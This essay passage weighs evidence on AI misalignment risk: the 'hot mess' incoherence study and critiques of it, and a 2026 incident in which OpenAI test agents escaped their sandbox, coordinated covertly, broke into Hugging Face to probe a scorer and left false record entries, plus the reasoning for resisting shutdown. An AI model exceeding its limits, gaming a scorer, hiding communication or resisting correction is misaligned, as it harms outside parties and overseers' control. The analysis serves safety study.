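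Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such an accident could kill many people, but an agent that keeps losing track of its plans would struggle to take over the world.

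### What happens when the scatter goes

This offers only limited comfort, because extra spending removes scattered errors most easily. If someone steps on the faulty scale sixteen times and averages the readings, the squared error from scatter falls from 16 to 1. The squared error from bias stays at 4, so its share of the total rises from 20% to 80%.

Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern in o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each science question and averaged up to 32 at a time. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias didn't change. A buyer who pays for voting or other checks may therefore get a system that fails much less often but is more consistent when it does fail. But voting can't change actions an agent has already taken, so some variance may remain in the work that matters most for the reliability route.

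Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. As models become more capable, the first gap and the scatter may both shrink towards zero. They worry that the second gap would remain and then dominate. The email agent has this problem, since it does exactly what its training rewarded. Their study is therefore mildly reassuring about goals that arise by accident in training, but not about goals that developers reward by mistake.

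### Objections to the study

RobertM's *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that the measure describes only how errors are divided, so a highly capable system that hardly ever erred could still score as very incoherent. RobertM also notes that the incoherence of Google's Gemma 3 models fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions. The small models that imitated the bowl program missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, so their failure is little evidence of whether a capable system would pursue the wrong thing.

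In the comments on that post, one of the study's researchers apologised for overstatements in the accompanying blog post and said the team had revised it, but defended the main finding. The researcher argued that the pattern might persist because companies work hard to reduce the total number of errors but make no particular effort to change the balance between consistent errors and ones that differ each time. The researcher added that errors that differ each time are less likely to add up to a single harmful plan. RobertM, replying to a different commenter, argued that a system deceiving its developers could look scattered and friendly for as long as they were measuring it.

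Another commenter objected that randomness is sometimes the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and the measure could count that as noise.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer attempts scatter more. A short argument may make only one or two of a question's listed answers look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. The questions would then cause the extra scatter, whichever model was answering. This wouldn't explain the software results as easily, since those tasks had no list of answers to choose from.

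*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that "incoherence" lumps together three different problems. An agent may lose track of a warning it read much earlier, fail to look for a danger it could easily have found, or understand the situation and act badly anyway. To test for the first problem, the post proposes repeating the warning just before the agent acts. If the agent then behaves well, it had only lost track of the warning. The post expects most of the failures to be of this kind, though nobody had yet run the test. It also argues that muddled agents are a serious danger in themselves if people deploy them everywhere, which resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

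Even a muddled system could be powerful. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the theory in 2023 and worked on the later study, suggested that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By that rule, a system with an ability of 1,000 that wastes 90% of it is still more capable than one with an ability of 50 that wastes nothing.

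The study is probably good evidence about how 2025 models failed on long tasks and weak evidence about superintelligence. The systems it tested had little opportunity to carry out a harmful plan, but more capable agents had that opportunity in 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

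Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six unpaid days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

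The agents were trying to get a good score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents soon got an answer by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had got their answers, so this extra effort gained them nothing.

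This is close to the email agent's mistake. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could do the tasks, but the agents pursued a passing score instead. They were also reliable in the second sense, because they hardly ever gave up. OpenAI found that a related kind of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model because the training reinforced it. At least in that run, training seems to have made the model better at getting results but not equally good at respecting limits.

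Wijk and colleagues read the written reasoning of many of the agents and found that they had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but had joined anyway. Of the 533 agents active in the group while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly took part. Earlier accounts had made the attack sound more innocent. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

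That much agreement doesn't look like scatter. But the agents weren't independent. They read one another's messages and adopted one another's goals, so one agent's bad idea could spread to hundreds. They also got in each other's way, and some refused to take part or tried to stop others. The incident therefore had some of the mess that Hägele and colleagues describe, but this didn't prevent the break-in. The incident also supports their advice to worry more about systems that exploit a badly chosen reward.

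The two kinds of reliability can conflict. As a remedy, OpenAI now wants training to reward agents for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping, but a test that counts only finished tasks would score stopping as a failure. A customer who pays only for finished tasks may therefore encourage the same persistence that caused problems with OpenAI's agents.

### How much the incidents show

OpenAI's agents knowingly exceeded their instructions, worked together for days and broke into a real company without anyone telling them to. This shows that capable systems can pursue an unintended aim over many steps, which was mostly a theoretical worry in 2023.

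The incident was still a very long way from existential harm. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the agents. In a summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When they tried to disguise their actions, they were usually trying to fool the scorer.

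The slow response is more worrying. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first agent left a message for others on 12 May, and an internal team noticed such messages and unauthorized internet access later that month. OpenAI uncovered the affair only after an alert on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports the company's conclusion that its alignment had failed as much as its security.

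OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators thinks it might be the last one people get. This is a personal judgement, and it is hard to know whether later agents would do something worse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether the agents would have been willing to go further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused their behaviour.

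Anthropic had this problem too. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that had been set up wrongly. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This decision is evidence for both sides. A leading company had built a model it couldn't trust to follow instructions, but it found this out before release and gave up the sales.

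These events could lead to an existential catastrophe only if people also gave such agents far wider powers, failed to notice that the agents' aims were wrong, and then were unable to correct them.

### Whether people will grant wide powers

Reliability makes people less inclined to supervise. Someone who reviews 200 of an agent's decisions a day finds two errors if the agent is 99% accurate. At 99.999%, they find one about every two working years. Hardly anybody could stay attentive for that long, and an employer would struggle to justify the salary. Competitors that had already removed their reviewers would be faster and cheaper. As agents become able to complete longer tasks, the same pressure to remove reviewers applies to larger decisions.

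The best-known case against this is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the study by Rabanser and colleagues. They argue that people can keep control of AI and that its adoption will be slow. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, even if the models improve quickly, because a laboratory invention has to become a useful product and organisations then have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospital programs that were meant to predict conditions such as sepsis but often failed in real use, and to the unusual situations that have held back self-driving cars.

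Radiology fits their view. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better, a prediction he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

Slow adoption gives people time to discover problems while the stakes are low, since a company will usually try an agent on minor work before trusting it with anything vital. But medicine is unusually cautious, and businesses adopted programming agents within a couple of years, even though the agents often failed. OpenAI's agents also got much of their access without anyone granting it. Strict limits on an agent help only if the agent can't bypass them.

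### Whether a wrong aim could go unnoticed

Customers want obedience as well as results. A bank that pays for a reliable agent doesn't want one that moves money without being told to, and a developer whose agents did so would soon lose business. This demand is perhaps the best reason to expect the two kinds of reliability to improve together, and OpenAI's own figures support that expectation. When OpenAI repeated the security test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

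However, customers can punish only what they see, and the owner of the email agent sees an empty inbox either way. Some customers may also not care how an agent gets its results if someone else is harmed, as Hugging Face was. Customers also have no say over how a company uses models that it never sells, such as the main model in the July incident, which ran without the protections that customers get.

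Obvious faults rarely last long. For about a day in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered most questions, even ones about the weather, with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. People noticed the error because it was so consistent. A Prospect columnist suggests that an engineer may have made a mistake in the chatbot's standing instructions. The columnist sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor but takes such episodes as a sign that AI isn't a normal technology, because even its makers can't predict what it will do.

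Developers are most likely to miss rare faults. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one task out of ten million, and its developer tests it on 100,000 tasks. The test has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If customers then give the agent 100 million tasks a day, the disaster happens about ten times a day. Rabanser and colleagues mention that American regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion hours of flight. To be 95% sure from testing alone that an AI system met the same standard, a developer would need about three billion hours of operation without a catastrophic error.

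Aircraft makers don't rely on testing alone because they can also calculate how a part will behave, which AI developers can't yet do for a large model. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They also don't assess whether an agent has the right values, so a system could do well on their measures and still pursue the wrong goal.

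Even so, people would quickly notice a disaster that happened ten times a day. To threaten humanity, the first failure would have to be irreversible, or the system would have to behave well until it could do lasting damage. Monitoring can help with both. OpenAI says that its system for reading agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The July agents mostly stated their plans openly in that reasoning, which makes this kind of monitoring look promising. But Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the agents' records they assessed contained false entries. These were small trials, and the agents didn't seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning; a system that did would be much harder to catch.

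### Whether correction could fail

An agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off. A capable system with almost any long-term aim would therefore have some reason to prevent people from stopping or changing it, even if that aim had nothing to do with survival. Hägele and colleagues describe the classic version of this worry, in which a superhuman system seizes power as a step towards some other goal. Resisting correction would take many steps, and a clumsy attempt would alert people, so a more reliable system would be more likely to succeed.

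The July incident included a small correction that failed. Early that month, OpenAI rebuilt the service that agents had been misusing and withdrew the access they had gained. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and found a new way to communicate. The people who repaired the service didn't know that the agents had been messaging each other, so they fixed a security fault without realising that the agents would look for another.

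But the second correction worked. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the research model and delayed further training. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers and couldn't prevent this. To escape correction permanently, a system would have to get computers, electricity and money, and keep them while governments and companies, probably with AI systems of their own, tried to shut it down. Nothing in the public record of 2026 comes close to this. If Hägele and colleagues are right that errors become more scattered over long tasks, such an effort would also be unusually hard to sustain.

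These obstacles would matter less for a system far more capable than today's, and some of them depend on choices that people haven't yet made. Companies could give agents their own budgets and control of data centres, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it where its developer can't switch it off. Even if AI systems never resisted correction, people could come to depend on them so heavily that turning them off would cause intolerable harm. That would resemble gradual disempowerment more than a takeover, and it could happen even if the systems did exactly what each user asked.
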